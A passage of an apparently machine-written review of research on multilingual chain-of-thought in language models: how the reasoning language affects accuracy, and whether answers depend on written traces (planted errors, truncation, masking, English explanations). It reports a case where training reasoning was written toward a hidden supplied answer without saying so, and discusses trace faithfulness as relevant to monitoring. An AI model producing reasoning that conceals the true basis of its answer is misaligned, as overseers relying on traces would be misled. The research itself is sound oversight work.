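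Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to reason in a particular language often reduces accuracy, but their largest model, the 70-billion-parameter R1-Llama, improved slightly. Across the 14 languages other than English, its published scores on the exam questions average 67.5% with an instruction and 70.2% with an opening phrase. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 62% in Bengali but fell from 40% to 36% in Yoruba. The smaller R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy in Bengali fell from 56% to 34%.

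Some of the loss may come from the opening phrase rather than the language. Zhao and colleagues found a loss even in English, the language the model would have used anyway. R1-Qwen-14B solved 93% of English school maths problems with an instruction and 84% with the phrase. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that a ready-made opening steers a model away from its usual way of starting.

Barua and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting the reasoning language the same way in both conditions. They gave models competition maths problems in nine languages and used opening phrases to make them reason either in English or in the language of the problem. The largest model in their main series, with 32 billion parameters, was on average 28.8 percentage points less accurate when it reasoned in the problem's language than when it reasoned in English. When reasoning in any of the nine languages,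 it did no better than a 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English.

The test makes the gap look wider than it is, partly because Barua and colleagues marked even correct answers wrong if their reasoning traces failed the language check. In an additional test, R1-Llama-70B's accuracy on Japanese problems was 55.0% when it reasoned in English and 6.0% when it reasoned in Japanese, but only 25.3% of the Japanese traces passed the check. Without Japanese, the model's average gap falls from 28.4 points to 25.8.

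The other feature is a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The 32-billion-parameter model's responses to Telugu problems averaged about 31,100 tokens when it reasoned in Telugu and 10,700 when it reasoned in English, so many of the Telugu traces must have hit the limit before reaching an answer. A higher limit might have let some of them finish, but others were probably stuck repeating the same text, which Barua and colleagues describe as a common failure in languages with little training text.

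On shorter exam questions, the gap was much narrower, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better in Chinese and French than in English. Barua and colleagues attribute this to length, since models can apparently sustain a short argument in another language but not a long one. The exam questions also cover many subjects besides maths, so length may not be the only reason.

The kinds of errors also changed with the language of reasoning. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify a sample of R1-Llama-70B's wrong answers. Faulty logic accounted for 47.6% of them when the model reasoned in English and 34.4% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. Broken output, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% to 11.3%. In Telugu, the share of errors caused by a missing or misused concept rose from 14% to 28%. Someone who reads a trace that the model was forced to write in Telugu, hoping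 to learn how it usually goes wrong, may therefore find mistakes it wouldn't have made in English.

Reasoning in the language of the evidence can help. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that answers German questions by searching German documents. The system did clearly better when forced to reason in German than when forced to reason in French, although the underlying model normally scores higher in French. Forced German reasoning still didn't beat the model's usual English reasoning, which had the advantage of not being forced.

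### Swapping traces between languages

A lower score could mean that the model misread the question, reasoned badly about it, or reasoned well but failed to use the result. To investigate, Zhao and colleagues gave a model a question in one language together with the trace it had written for the same question in another.

Zhao and colleagues tested R1-Qwen-14B on the MGSM school maths problems in 11 languages. The model had to answer from the question and a borrowed reasoning trace, with no further reasoning. They ran the experiment first with traces the model had written under an instruction, then with traces it had written after an opening phrase, and finally with Google Translate's English translations of the second set.

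The exchange between Chinese and Telugu had the most striking results. The figures are the share of problems solved, using traces written after an opening phrase:

| | Chinese trace | Telugu trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Chinese question** | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| **Telugu question** | 0.87 | 0.28 |

With a Chinese trace, the model did almost as well on Telugu questions as on Chinese ones, but with a Telugu trace it did badly on both. Switching the language of the trace changed accuracy by 48 to 59 points, while switching the language of the question changed it by 1 to 12.

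Once the model had good reasoning to work with, it could have answered the Telugu questions without understanding them. The answers are numbers, and a completed solution normally states the result, so the model could have copied it without reading the question. Zhao and colleagues' separate tests with planted errors suggest that it often does copy.

A borrowed trace also includes the model's interpretation of the original question. When Zhao and colleagues only instructed R1-Qwen-14B to think in Telugu, just 2% of its reasoning was in Telugu, and it solved 40% of the Telugu problems. It solved 28% when the opening phrase forced it to reason in Telugu, and 87% when it was given the Chinese trace. Forcing the language therefore accounts for about 12 of the 59 points between the Telugu and Chinese traces. Much of the rest probably comes from misunderstanding the Telugu question. Barua and colleagues'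 results are consistent with this explanation, since models did markedly worse on Telugu, Marathi and Swahili problems than on English ones even when they reasoned in English.

The language of the question still had some effect. With Swahili traces, the model solved 33% of the problems asked in English and 26% of those asked in Swahili, a difference of about 18 problems out of 250. Having the question in English apparently helped it correct a few of the mistakes in the Swahili trace. But it solved 84% of the English problems with its own English traces, so the English question made up for only a small part of the accuracy lost to the poor Swahili traces.

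When Zhao and colleagues translated the weak Swahili and Telugu traces into English before inserting them, accuracy was generally higher than with the originals. They conclude that models make better use of reasoning in English even when its meaning is the same. The translation software may instead have improved the content by turning garbled sentences into clearer ones. Translating good English traces into Swahili would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment only translated into English.

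Large differences between the traces remained after translation into English. This is the experiment's best evidence that the traces differed in content and not just in language. For these maths problems, then, the content of the trace had a larger effect than its language or the language of the question.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the set of correctly answered questions changed least when they swapped traces between related languages, such as English and German. As with their comparison of answers, this may partly reflect high accuracy in both languages. The result doesn't show that the English and German traces made the same points.

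A moral dilemma would be a harder test, because the model has no number to copy. Li and colleagues had each model write a new trace for each reasoning language, so the content of the reasons could have changed along with the language. Translating a model's Chinese reasons into English and giving them back to it would show whether the leniency comes from the reasons' content or their language.

### More varied answers

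The reasoning language can affect answers even when both the question and the answer are in English. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four open models 100 open-ended questions in English. They used opening phrases to make the models reason in one of 15 languages and then answer in English. For each reasoning language, they collected 15 answers to each question and counted how many were meaningfully different.

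Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, an average of 5.4 in the other languages, and 6.2 in Hebrew. Quality, as scored by GPT-4o mini on a 100-point scale, fell by about one point on average. For the other three models, variety rose by a similar amount and quality fell slightly more.

This is a problem for studies that measure ordinary variation only in English, as Sun and colleagues did with their reworded questions. If traces vary as these answers do, two Hebrew traces for the same question will differ more than two English ones. An English control would then underestimate how much of the difference between an English trace and a Hebrew trace is due to chance.

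But chance doesn't seem to explain all the differences between languages. When Xu and Zhang took one answer from each of the 15 reasoning languages, Qwen3-8B gave about 6.6 different answers, more than when it reasoned repeatedly in any single language.

The effect extended to questions about values. Xu and Zhang gave models multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and scored how varied their answers were, from 0 (always the same option) to 100. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0 with English reasoning, 52.0 when they translated the questions into 15 languages, and 59.0 when they kept the questions in English and varied the reasoning language. The order was the same for the other three models. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the reasoning language itself affects judgements. However, Xu and Zhang had only one answer per language, so they can't tell which differences would recur.

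### Traces that users can read

A model is more likely to answer a Telugu speaker correctly if it reasons in English, but the user may then be unable to read the trace to check it. The developer can force the model to reason in Telugu so that the user can read the trace, but the reasoning may be different and worse. With R1-Qwen-14B, this also lowers the share of correct answers from 40% to 28%.

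Translating the English trace afterwards avoids this loss. The user then reads a version of the text that came before the answer, with any translation errors. A trace forced into the user's language also comes before its answer, but it can't explain the answer the model would have given without that constraint.

Sun and colleagues' consistency scores measure how far traces agree when models have to write them in the language of the question. If the models would normally reason in English about a Hindi question, their usual traces might agree more closely.

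### Training models to reason in other languages

Developers can instead train a model to reason in the user's language, but few good reasoning traces exist in languages other than English and Chinese. Barua and colleagues compared translating 1,000 English traces into each language with having DeepSeek-R1 write traces for the same questions directly in that language. Models trained on the translations did better in most languages, by an average of 24.2 points in Chinese and 9.2 in French. For languages with little training text, training on 1,000 translated traces also worked better than training on 20,000 English ones. In Telugu, for example, accuracy on the exam questions rose from 15.5% to 34.0%.

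A model trained on translated English solutions learns to reproduce them in other languages. If its reasoning traces later agree across languages, that may be partly because it learned from the same solutions in each language.

Mofakhami and colleagues trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the same data, except that one version's reasoning traces were all in English and the other's were in 45 languages. The multilingual version reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on each of six benchmarks. Outside English, its accuracy was at most two or three points below the English-reasoning version's on five of them. On the sixth, advanced maths, it scored 11.1% against 18.6%. Neither version needed an opening phrase to set its reasoning language, so this is a cleaner estimate than most of how much accuracy is lost when a model reasons in a language other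 than English.

Small differences between separately trained models can be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained Qwen3.6 three times on the same Greek data, changing only the random seed, and its average score varied by 7.7 points.

They also report an early comparison in which reasoning in Greek seemed to lower their trained model's score. The model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the English set had an easier mix of questions. When they used the same questions, required the same answer language and varied only the language of the trace, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

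Their final models reasoned in Greek for about 98% of Greek questions and in English for English ones. The Qwen version scored 83.3% in maths, down from 92.9% before training, mostly because it often failed to put its answer on the requested line. Among responses that followed the format, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. So reasoning in Greek seems to have reduced maths accuracy only slightly, although the model was still about four points worse at common-sense questions.

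Reasoning in a language doesn't automatically make a model better at questions about the culture. After Jinnai trained a model to reason in Japanese, every reasoning trace on the tested benchmarks contained Japanese, even when the question was in English. The model remained competitive on most English tasks but did worse on questions about Japanese morality and cultural bias than the model it was based on. Jinnai suspects that the training data, mostly maths and code, weakened the model's social judgement.

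Training can also add sentences to a trace that are unrelated to the problem. In the Japanese model, 84.8% of traces began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai's explanation is that the training gave no reward for traces under ten tokens, and this question was an easy way to reach that length. If that is right, the question is not a sign of caution.

To teach a related model to use software tools, Jinnai put the correct answer in the prompt, had the model write Japanese reasoning that led to it, and used that reasoning as training data. The reasoning didn't mention the supplied answer and read as though the model had worked it out. A Japanese speaker who followed every step could still be wrong about where the answer came from.

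## Whether answers depend on the written reasoning in each language

If a model uses its reasoning trace to reach an answer, damaging the trace should sometimes change the answer. Researchers test this by cutting part of the trace, blanking it out or inserting a mistake, then having the model answer again from the question and the damaged trace. Lanham and colleagues ran these tests in English, and two later studies extended them to other languages. Zhao and colleagues found that models relied more on the trace in languages other than English when solving maths problems. Resck and colleagues found that models relied on it more in languages with little training text, but only on questions that test knowledge.

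Tests that add a mistake to a model's written reasoning, or remove steps from it, can be hard to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, but it may also have corrected the mistake or filled in the missing steps. If the answer changes, the model used something in the reasoning, which could be the whole argument or just the last number.

### Wrong numbers in maths reasoning

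Zhao and colleagues used traces that eight models had written for the MGSM school maths problems, after an opening phrase in each of 11 languages. They changed a number in the last sentence of each trace, so that a trace concluding that 18 eggs were left might now say 23. Then they counted how often the model gave the planted number as its answer:

| | English | Average of the other ten languages | Range of the other ten |
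|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 46% | 45% | 16–69% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 59% | 46–71% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 49% | 33–65% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 53% | 28–63% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 53% | 40–61% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 37% | 7–56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3–10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 6% | 2–20% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces outside English. R1-Qwen-32B fits this conclusion well, but only the three largest R1 models show the pattern. One of those three, R1-Llama-70B, copied the number even less often in Chinese (7%) than in English. The three smaller R1 models copied it about as often in English as in other languages.

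Copying rates don't track the amount of training text in each language either. R1-Qwen-32B copied the number about as often in Chinese (59%) as in Swahili (60%), and its lowest rate outside English was in Telugu (40%). For this model, English is an exception rather than part of a gradual trend.

Copying a final number may also be a shallow form of dependence. The planted number contradicts the calculation before it, so a model that followed the calculation might reject it. R1-Qwen-32B may copy the number less in English because it doesn't need the written reasoning, or because it makes better use of the earlier steps. In the second case, less copying would mean more reliance on the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues describe copying as reliance on the "surface form" of the reasoning, but they also treat a larger fall in accuracy after the change as a sign of stronger faithfulness.

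### Cutting the trace

Zhao and colleagues also divided each reasoning trace into thirds and removed one third at a time. For the R1 models, removing the first or middle third never lowered accuracy by more than 17 percentage points, while removing the last third lowered it by up to 59.

Removing the last third of the reasoning trace lowered R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy about as much in English (26 points) as in nine of the other ten languages (25 points on average). In the tenth, Telugu, accuracy rose by 22 points, and removing the first third raised it by 36. So many Telugu answers changed that they evidently did depend on the trace, but the trace had been leading to wrong answers. Accuracy falls only when more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, so it is a poor measure of reliance on the trace where the original reasoning was bad.

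Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested how early three R1-Qwen models could answer by cutting each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length and asking for an immediate answer. With no trace, R1-Qwen-32B solved about a fifth of the school maths problems at the first attempt in English, French and Chinese.

A model might answer early because it has worked out the result, or because the visible part of the trace already states it. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues compute

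score = ∫₀¹ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*

where *a*(*r*) is the share of problems the model solves when it sees a fraction *r* of its trace, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those in which the visible part already contains the right answer. If the model solves 60% of the problems halfway through, and a quarter of those traces already state the answer, the halfway point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

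R1-Qwen-32B scored 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. The Swahili and Telugu scores are lower partly because the model solves fewer problems in those languages even with the full trace. On competition maths, it scored 0.06 or less in every language, so it could rarely give the answer before the answer appeared in the trace.

On easy problems in English, then, the model often doesn't need the end of its trace, which may be one reason a wrong number there does less harm. This can't be the only reason, because the model scored almost as high in German (0.51) and Spanish (0.52) as in English, yet it copied the planted number in 43% of cases in German and 51% in Spanish, compared with 12% in English.

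The effect of cutting a trace short also depends on where the answer appears in it. Liu and colleagues found that another model, Nemotron-32B, often wrote the right answer within the first fifth of its trace and then went on checking it. Removing the end of such a trace leaves the answer in place, so an unchanged final answer doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect.

### Whether the models had memorised the problems

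The two Qwen3 models almost never copied the planted number. Zhao and colleagues suggest data contamination as a possible reason. If the problems were in the training data, the models could recall the answers regardless of the trace's conclusion.

But a model that had memorised the answers should also be able to give them from an incomplete trace. Removing the last third lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by 75 and 76 points in English. Removing the first third, which leaves the conclusion in place, still lowered them by 54 and 62 points, compared with 2 points for R1-Qwen-32B. Drops this large suggest that the Qwen3 models had trouble giving a usable answer from any damaged trace. They may have rejected the planted number simply because it conflicted with an earlier result in the trace.

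Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation directly, though only in the R1-Qwen models. They took problems that a model could solve without a trace and changed one number in each, so that the right answer should change too. With ten attempts per problem and no trace, R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and to between 27% and 47% in the other languages. When it could write a new trace, it gave the old answer to between 16% and 26% across all 11 languages. About a tenth of the edits hadn't changed the right answer, so these figures overstate memorisation. The model probably remembers some answers but seems to work out most of them.

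### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

Resck and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Professionals had translated the 1,347 questions from English. Four of the eight subjects mainly test knowledge (clinical knowledge, professional medicine, world religions and global facts), and the other four test reasoning (formal logic and three kinds of maths).

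Resck and colleagues damaged each reasoning trace in four separate ways. They kept only the first third, replaced every character with a dot, had a larger model replace one word with its opposite, or had the larger model paraphrase the first three quarters and the original model complete the rest. The paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, twice as often as the one-word replacements did, so Resck and colleagues count them as damage too, even though a paraphrase should preserve the meaning.

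They measured how much less likely the original answer became. If its probability was *z* with the original trace and *z*′ with the damaged one, then

drop in log-probability = log *z* − log *z*′

This measure gives a drop of 0.69 whether the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45 or from 0.6 to 0.3, because the probability halves each time. Models tend to be less certain of their answers in languages with little training text, so the probability would have less room to fall in those languages if the drop were measured in percentage points. This measure avoids that problem and also detects changes too small to alter the chosen answer.

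Resck and colleagues then estimated how the average drop changes with each tenfold increase in the amount of text in a language, using a large web collection as a guide. A negative number means more reliance on the trace in languages with less text:

| Damage to the trace | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first third kept | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Replaced with dots | −0.15 | 0.08 |
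| One-word mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The collection has almost eight orders of magnitude more English than Yoruba, so these effects add up. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the average drop was about 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English. For all four kinds of damage, the number was lower for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, and three of these differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

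### How often and how much

An average drop can hide two different patterns. A mistake that moves 10% of answers by 4 gives the same average, 0.4, as one that moves 40% of answers by 1. Resck and colleagues therefore split reliance into a rate and a magnitude:

reliance = share of answers that move × average drop among those that move

On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake in the written reasoning affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The drop among affected answers wasn't clearly larger in languages with less text. Resck and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning more often in these languages, but not more heavily.

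An answer counts as "moved" if its log-probability drops by more than 0.01, so even a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 is enough. Far fewer answers actually changed. On world religions, the subject with the steepest trend, the mistake changed about 2% of answers in English and 10% in Yoruba.

The contrast between knowledge and reasoning questions also appeared when the same model answered the same question in both languages. On knowledge questions, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the figures were 73 and 40.

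### Whether recall explains the pattern

The Reliance Hypothesis holds that a model follows its trace, including any mistakes, when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in Yoruba than in English. Maths problems have to be worked out in any language, so the amount of training text in that language should matter less for them. Lanham and colleagues had similarly suggested that, on English tasks, models may have relied most on their traces for algebra and logic because they could do little without them.

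If this is right, confidence should help explain the link between the amount of training text and reliance on the written reasoning, because a model that knows less should be less sure of its answer. The evidence is mixed. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the probability of the final answer statistically accounted for 87% of the effect of the amount of training text. But three other measures of confidence in the same answer, such as its lead over the second choice, accounted for none of it. Resck and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are imprecise, because they come from only eight languages, and confidence and the amount of training text fall together across those languages. Confidence also fell at nearly the same rate for both kinds of question, so it can't explain why the pattern is stronger for knowledge questions.

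Resck and colleagues found that lower confidence went with more reliance on the written reasoning only when they compared whole languages. For one-word mistakes on knowledge questions, the correlation between confidence and reliance was −0.97 across the eight language averages but about zero among answers within a language. In Yoruba, for example, the mistake affected answers a model was unsure of no more, on average, than answers it was sure of. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups disappears within them.

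Resck and colleagues argue that a language-wide shortage of knowledge should produce this pattern. But their hypothesis is about whether a model can recall a particular answer, and a model can presumably recall some answers in Yoruba and not others. The ones it can't recall should depend more on the written reasoning than the ones it can.

The pattern may be missing within languages because confidence was measured after the model had written its trace. By then the model has usually chosen an option and is often almost certain of it, whether or not it could have recalled the answer without the trace. Asking each question first without a trace would show more directly which answers the model already knew.

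### How firm the Yoruba result is

The models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. In Yoruba, the figure was 69% for Qwen and 4% for Aya. The analysis gives each model equal weight, so about 54 Yoruba answers from Aya count as much as about 930 from Qwen. Aya also showed the largest difference between knowledge and reasoning questions, and Qwen the smallest. How much Qwen's answers to knowledge questions depended on the written reasoning had almost no correlation with the amount of training text (0.04).

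Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis on stricter subsets. These are the results for one-word mistakes:

| | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All usable answers | −0.16 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| Correct answers only | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Edits that really changed one word | −0.10 | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Groups of at least 30 answers | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
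| Gemma and Qwen only | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The difference has the same direction in every row, but in the last three it could be due to chance. The effect on knowledge questions alone is more robust. It is smaller in every subset, but it could be due to chance only among correct answers.

The editing model was told to substitute a single word in each trace, but the third row shows that it did so in 67% of English traces, 56% of Yoruba ones and 50% of Swahili ones. In some Swahili traces it rewrote or cut most of the text. The 4% and 35% figures therefore include some edits that did much more damage than one wrong word.

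Replacing the trace with dots avoids this problem, and the difference between the two kinds of question was then significant in 19 of 21 checks. But when Resck and colleagues counted changed answers instead of drops in probability, the difference came from the reasoning questions rather than the knowledge questions. The dots changed knowledge answers about equally often whatever the amount of training text, but changed reasoning answers less often in languages with little training text. This may be because a trace contributes less to a maths answer when the model can't do the maths in that language anyway, which is a different explanation from the Reliance Hypothesis.

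Resck and colleagues suggest that monitoring a model's reasoning may be most informative in low-resource languages, where researchers have tested it least. In Yoruba, though, only 31% of the usable answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Readers of a Yoruba trace may learn more about where the answer came from, but the answer will usually be wrong.

Resck and colleagues changed the input language and the reasoning language together, as Zhao and colleagues did. A model may follow a Yoruba trace because it recalls less when the question is in Yoruba, or because it treats Yoruba reasoning differently. Damaging an English trace attached to a Yoruba question would help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues did swap traces between languages, but they measured accuracy, not how much the model relied on the trace.

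### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhao and colleagues report that models' answers to maths problems depend more on the written reasoning in other languages than in English. Resck and colleagues find no general increase outside English on reasoning questions, most of which are also maths. The two findings conflict much less when compared more closely.

The two studies' results are compatible at the model sizes both cover. Resck and colleagues tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters also copied wrong numbers about as often in English as in other languages. English differed from the other languages only in the larger R1 models.

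Results from shortening the trace partly fit this pattern too. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of the trace, answers to reasoning questions changed more in languages with more text available. Removing the last third lowered the accuracy of the three smallest R1 models by more points in English than in any other language, although they also had more correct answers to lose in English.

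The measures also differ. Copying is measured by counting changed answers, while the main result in the other study is an average drop in log-probability. On reasoning questions, one-word mistakes lowered the answer's log-probability more often in languages with less text, by about two percentage points for each tenfold decrease in text, but the drops were smaller and the average stayed flat. The share of answers that changed rose by only about 0.2 points.

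Inserting a wrong number in the conclusion is also a stronger test of maths reasoning than inserting a wrong word, because replacing "greater" with "less" may leave every number in the solution intact.

The two studies examined different kinds of traces. Zhao and colleagues used reasoning models, which write long traces, and forced them to write in languages they often wouldn't have used otherwise. Resck and colleagues asked ordinary chat models to think step by step, and they note that reasoning models may rely on their traces differently.

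The difficulty of the questions may matter most. A large model can solve some school maths problems in English without writing anything, so for that model they resemble knowledge questions. The other study used smaller models, and its questions included college maths and abstract algebra. A model may depend less on the trace when it can recall the answer or work it out silently. If so, English should lose most of its advantage on competition problems, where Liu and colleagues found almost no early answers in any language. Planting wrong numbers in traces for those problems would test this.

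### Reliance and other kinds of faithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava note, as do Resck and colleagues, that in English and other languages, a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning omits something that influenced the answer.

A trace can also appear to support an answer without having affected it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Persian Classification Tasks*, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the faithfulness of reasoning on Persian tasks. Resck and colleagues report that the ratings depended more on the dataset and the model than on the language of the prompt. They add that this method can assess whether the reasoning seems to support the answer, but not whether the model used that reasoning to reach the answer. The ratings are therefore closer to a measure of plausibility, and they could be similar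 in two languages even if the model relied on its trace in only one of them.

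## Explaining a decision in English when the input is not

Companies and public services that receive requests in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese often review their models' decisions in English. In a banking example from Banerjee and colleagues, a customer reports in Hindi that money has left their account but hasn't arrived. The model sometimes summarizes this in English as just a failed transaction, which could send the support team looking for the wrong problem.

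Banerjee and colleagues tested whether asking for an explanation in English also changes the evidence a model quotes for its decision. In every combination they tested, hiding the quoted evidence changed the decision less often when the explanation was in English, and they conclude that English explanations are less faithful. But their measurements can't show whether the model chose worse evidence or its decisions had become harder to change.

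### One instruction changed

The study used three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In FEVER, it checks a claim against a passage, and in HateXplain, it decides whether a text is hate speech. Banerjee and colleagues machine-translated the three English question sets into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Hindi and gave them to two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

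The prompt, always in English, asked for a label, then one to three short, exact quotes from the input as evidence, and then a brief explanation. For each translated question, the researchers requested the explanation once in the input language and once in English. The evidence stayed in the input language both times.

The model saw the same translated text in both conditions, so a translation error can't by itself explain why the results differ, as it could in most comparisons between languages.

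### Three scores for quoted evidence

Suppose a model labels the hotel review "The room was filthy and the staff were rude" as negative and quotes "the staff were rude" as its evidence. A human annotator marked "filthy" and "rude" as the important words.

Span agreement measures how far the model's quotation overlaps with the words a person marked:

span agreement = 2 × shared words / (words quoted + words marked)

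The model quoted four words and the annotator marked two. One word was in both sets, so the score is 2 × 1 / (4 + 2) = 0.33.

Comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depends on the quoted evidence. The researcher replaces the quoted words with blanks and asks the model for the label again. The model still labels "The room was filthy and" as negative, so this item scores 0. If the label had changed, it would have scored 1.

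Sufficiency tests whether the evidence alone is enough to produce the same label. The researcher blanks out everything except "the staff were rude". The label is still negative, so this item scores 1. For a whole set of items, both scores are averages.

Banerjee and colleagues treat a fall in comprehensiveness together with a rise in sufficiency as a sign of a justification made up after the fact. The hotel review shows that the same pattern can occur when an explanation quotes a real reason but leaves out another. The rude staff may well have contributed to the label, but the filthy room, which the quotation omits, supported it too.

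### What happened when the explanation was in English

On e-SNLI in Hindi, Qwen's comprehensiveness fell from 0.719 with a Hindi explanation to 0.461 with an English one, while sufficiency rose from 0.253 to 0.387. The largest fall in comprehensiveness was on FEVER in Hindi, where Qwen went from 0.579 to 0.101. These are the average changes over the four languages when the explanation switched to English:

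| | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Qwen | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| e-SNLI, Llama | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| FEVER, Qwen | −0.37 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| FEVER, Llama | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| HateXplain, Qwen | −0.10 | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain, Llama | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. In 19 of them, the fall in comprehensiveness was unlikely to be due to chance. This fall was much larger for Qwen than for Llama, and its size might well differ for a third model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.01, so the models seem to have understood the questions about equally well in both conditions.

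Span agreement changed less consistently, rising in only 16 of the 24 combinations. For Qwen, it rose from 0.375 to 0.507 on e-SNLI in Bengali but fell on both e-SNLI and FEVER in Chinese. So the trade-off in the paper's subtitle, in which English explanations look better to people but are less faithful, doesn't hold in every combination.

On hate speech, span agreement rose in four combinations and fell in four. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slang and culturally specific cues get lost when the model explains itself in English. In one Chinese case, the model quoted a slur when it explained its decision in Chinese. In English, it quoted a longer passage without the slur, and hiding that passage didn't change the label. But the Chinese texts are machine translations of English ones, so they are a poor source of cues specific to Chinese. Posts written by Chinese speakers would be a better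 test.

The paper also estimates how often individual items followed each pattern, and these shares don't fit its main results. For Qwen on e-SNLI, comprehensiveness supposedly fell in 63% of items and rose in 19%. Each item scores either 0 or 1, so the average should have fallen by about 44 points, but it fell by 14.

### Output order and prompt wording

In the standard prompt, the model quotes its evidence before it writes any of the explanation. An English explanation therefore can't have influenced the choice of evidence, though the instruction to write one could have. When Banerjee and colleagues reversed the order, Qwen's comprehensiveness with English explanations changed by no more than 0.008. The model also chose largely the same evidence in both orders. (The average overlap is 0.78 in the main text and 0.87 in an appendix.)

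The model wrote the label first in both orders, so in both the input-language and English conditions it was quoting evidence for a decision it had already written down.

Banerjee and colleagues also reworded the e-SNLI prompts in five ways, which serves as a same-language control. For Qwen in Hindi, the fall of 0.258 in comprehensiveness was about eight times the standard deviation across wordings. The margin was much smaller elsewhere. For Llama in Bengali, the fall was 0.044, compared with a standard deviation of over 0.03.

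### Worse evidence or steadier labels

Comprehensiveness counts labels that change and sufficiency counts labels that stay the same, which makes the two hard to compare. Subtracting sufficiency from 1 puts both on the same footing. For Qwen on e-SNLI in Hindi, these are the shares of labels that changed:

| | Quoted evidence hidden | Everything else hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Hindi explanation** | 71.9% | 74.7% |
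| **English explanation** | 46.1% | 61.3% |

With an English explanation, the label changed less often whichever part the researchers hid. The same is true of the other 23 combinations.

This could mean that the model chose different evidence, as Banerjee and colleagues believe. It could also mean that the request for English made the model's labels more stable. If the researchers repeated that request when they asked about the masked text, the model may have been less affected by missing words. The model could then have quoted the same evidence in both conditions and still scored lower on comprehensiveness and higher on sufficiency.

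Comparing the quotations across the two reporting languages would help settle this, but the paper reports their overlap only between the two output orders.

The paper also doesn't report how many words Qwen quoted, and its examples show that the amount varied. In one, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and Qwen has to judge whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding both changed the label. When it explained its answer in English, it quoted only the rain, so the test hid less of the sentence, and the label stayed the same.

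Length can't explain the overall results, though, because sufficiency rose. Quoting less text should lower both comprehensiveness, because the researcher hides less, and sufficiency, because less remains.

A better control would be to hide random words as well. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) describes one way to do this, in a study of human readers. For each length of evidence, it used random passages with the same total number of words, split into as many pieces as a typical piece of evidence. If hiding random words also changed fewer labels when the explanation was in English, the steadier labels would be the cause. If it changed the same number in both conditions, Banerjee and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

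In 18 of the 24 combinations, comprehensiveness was higher when the question and explanation were both in another language than when both were in English, although Banerjee and colleagues treat the English results as an approximate upper limit on the quality of explanations. On FEVER, Qwen scored 0.271 for English questions and between 0.356 and 0.931 for the others. This is another reason for doubt, because English explanations may score low on comprehensiveness in general, even when the question is also in English.

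Memory could be part of the reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that masking tests suit language models badly because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows. Models can still predict a text's sentiment even after researchers remove every word that expresses it. A model can also judge some FEVER claims without any passage, such as that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. If a request for English makes such facts easier to recall, hiding the evidence would matter less. Qwen's largest falls were on FEVER, which would fit this explanation, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't test the models without the passage.

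### How much masking can show

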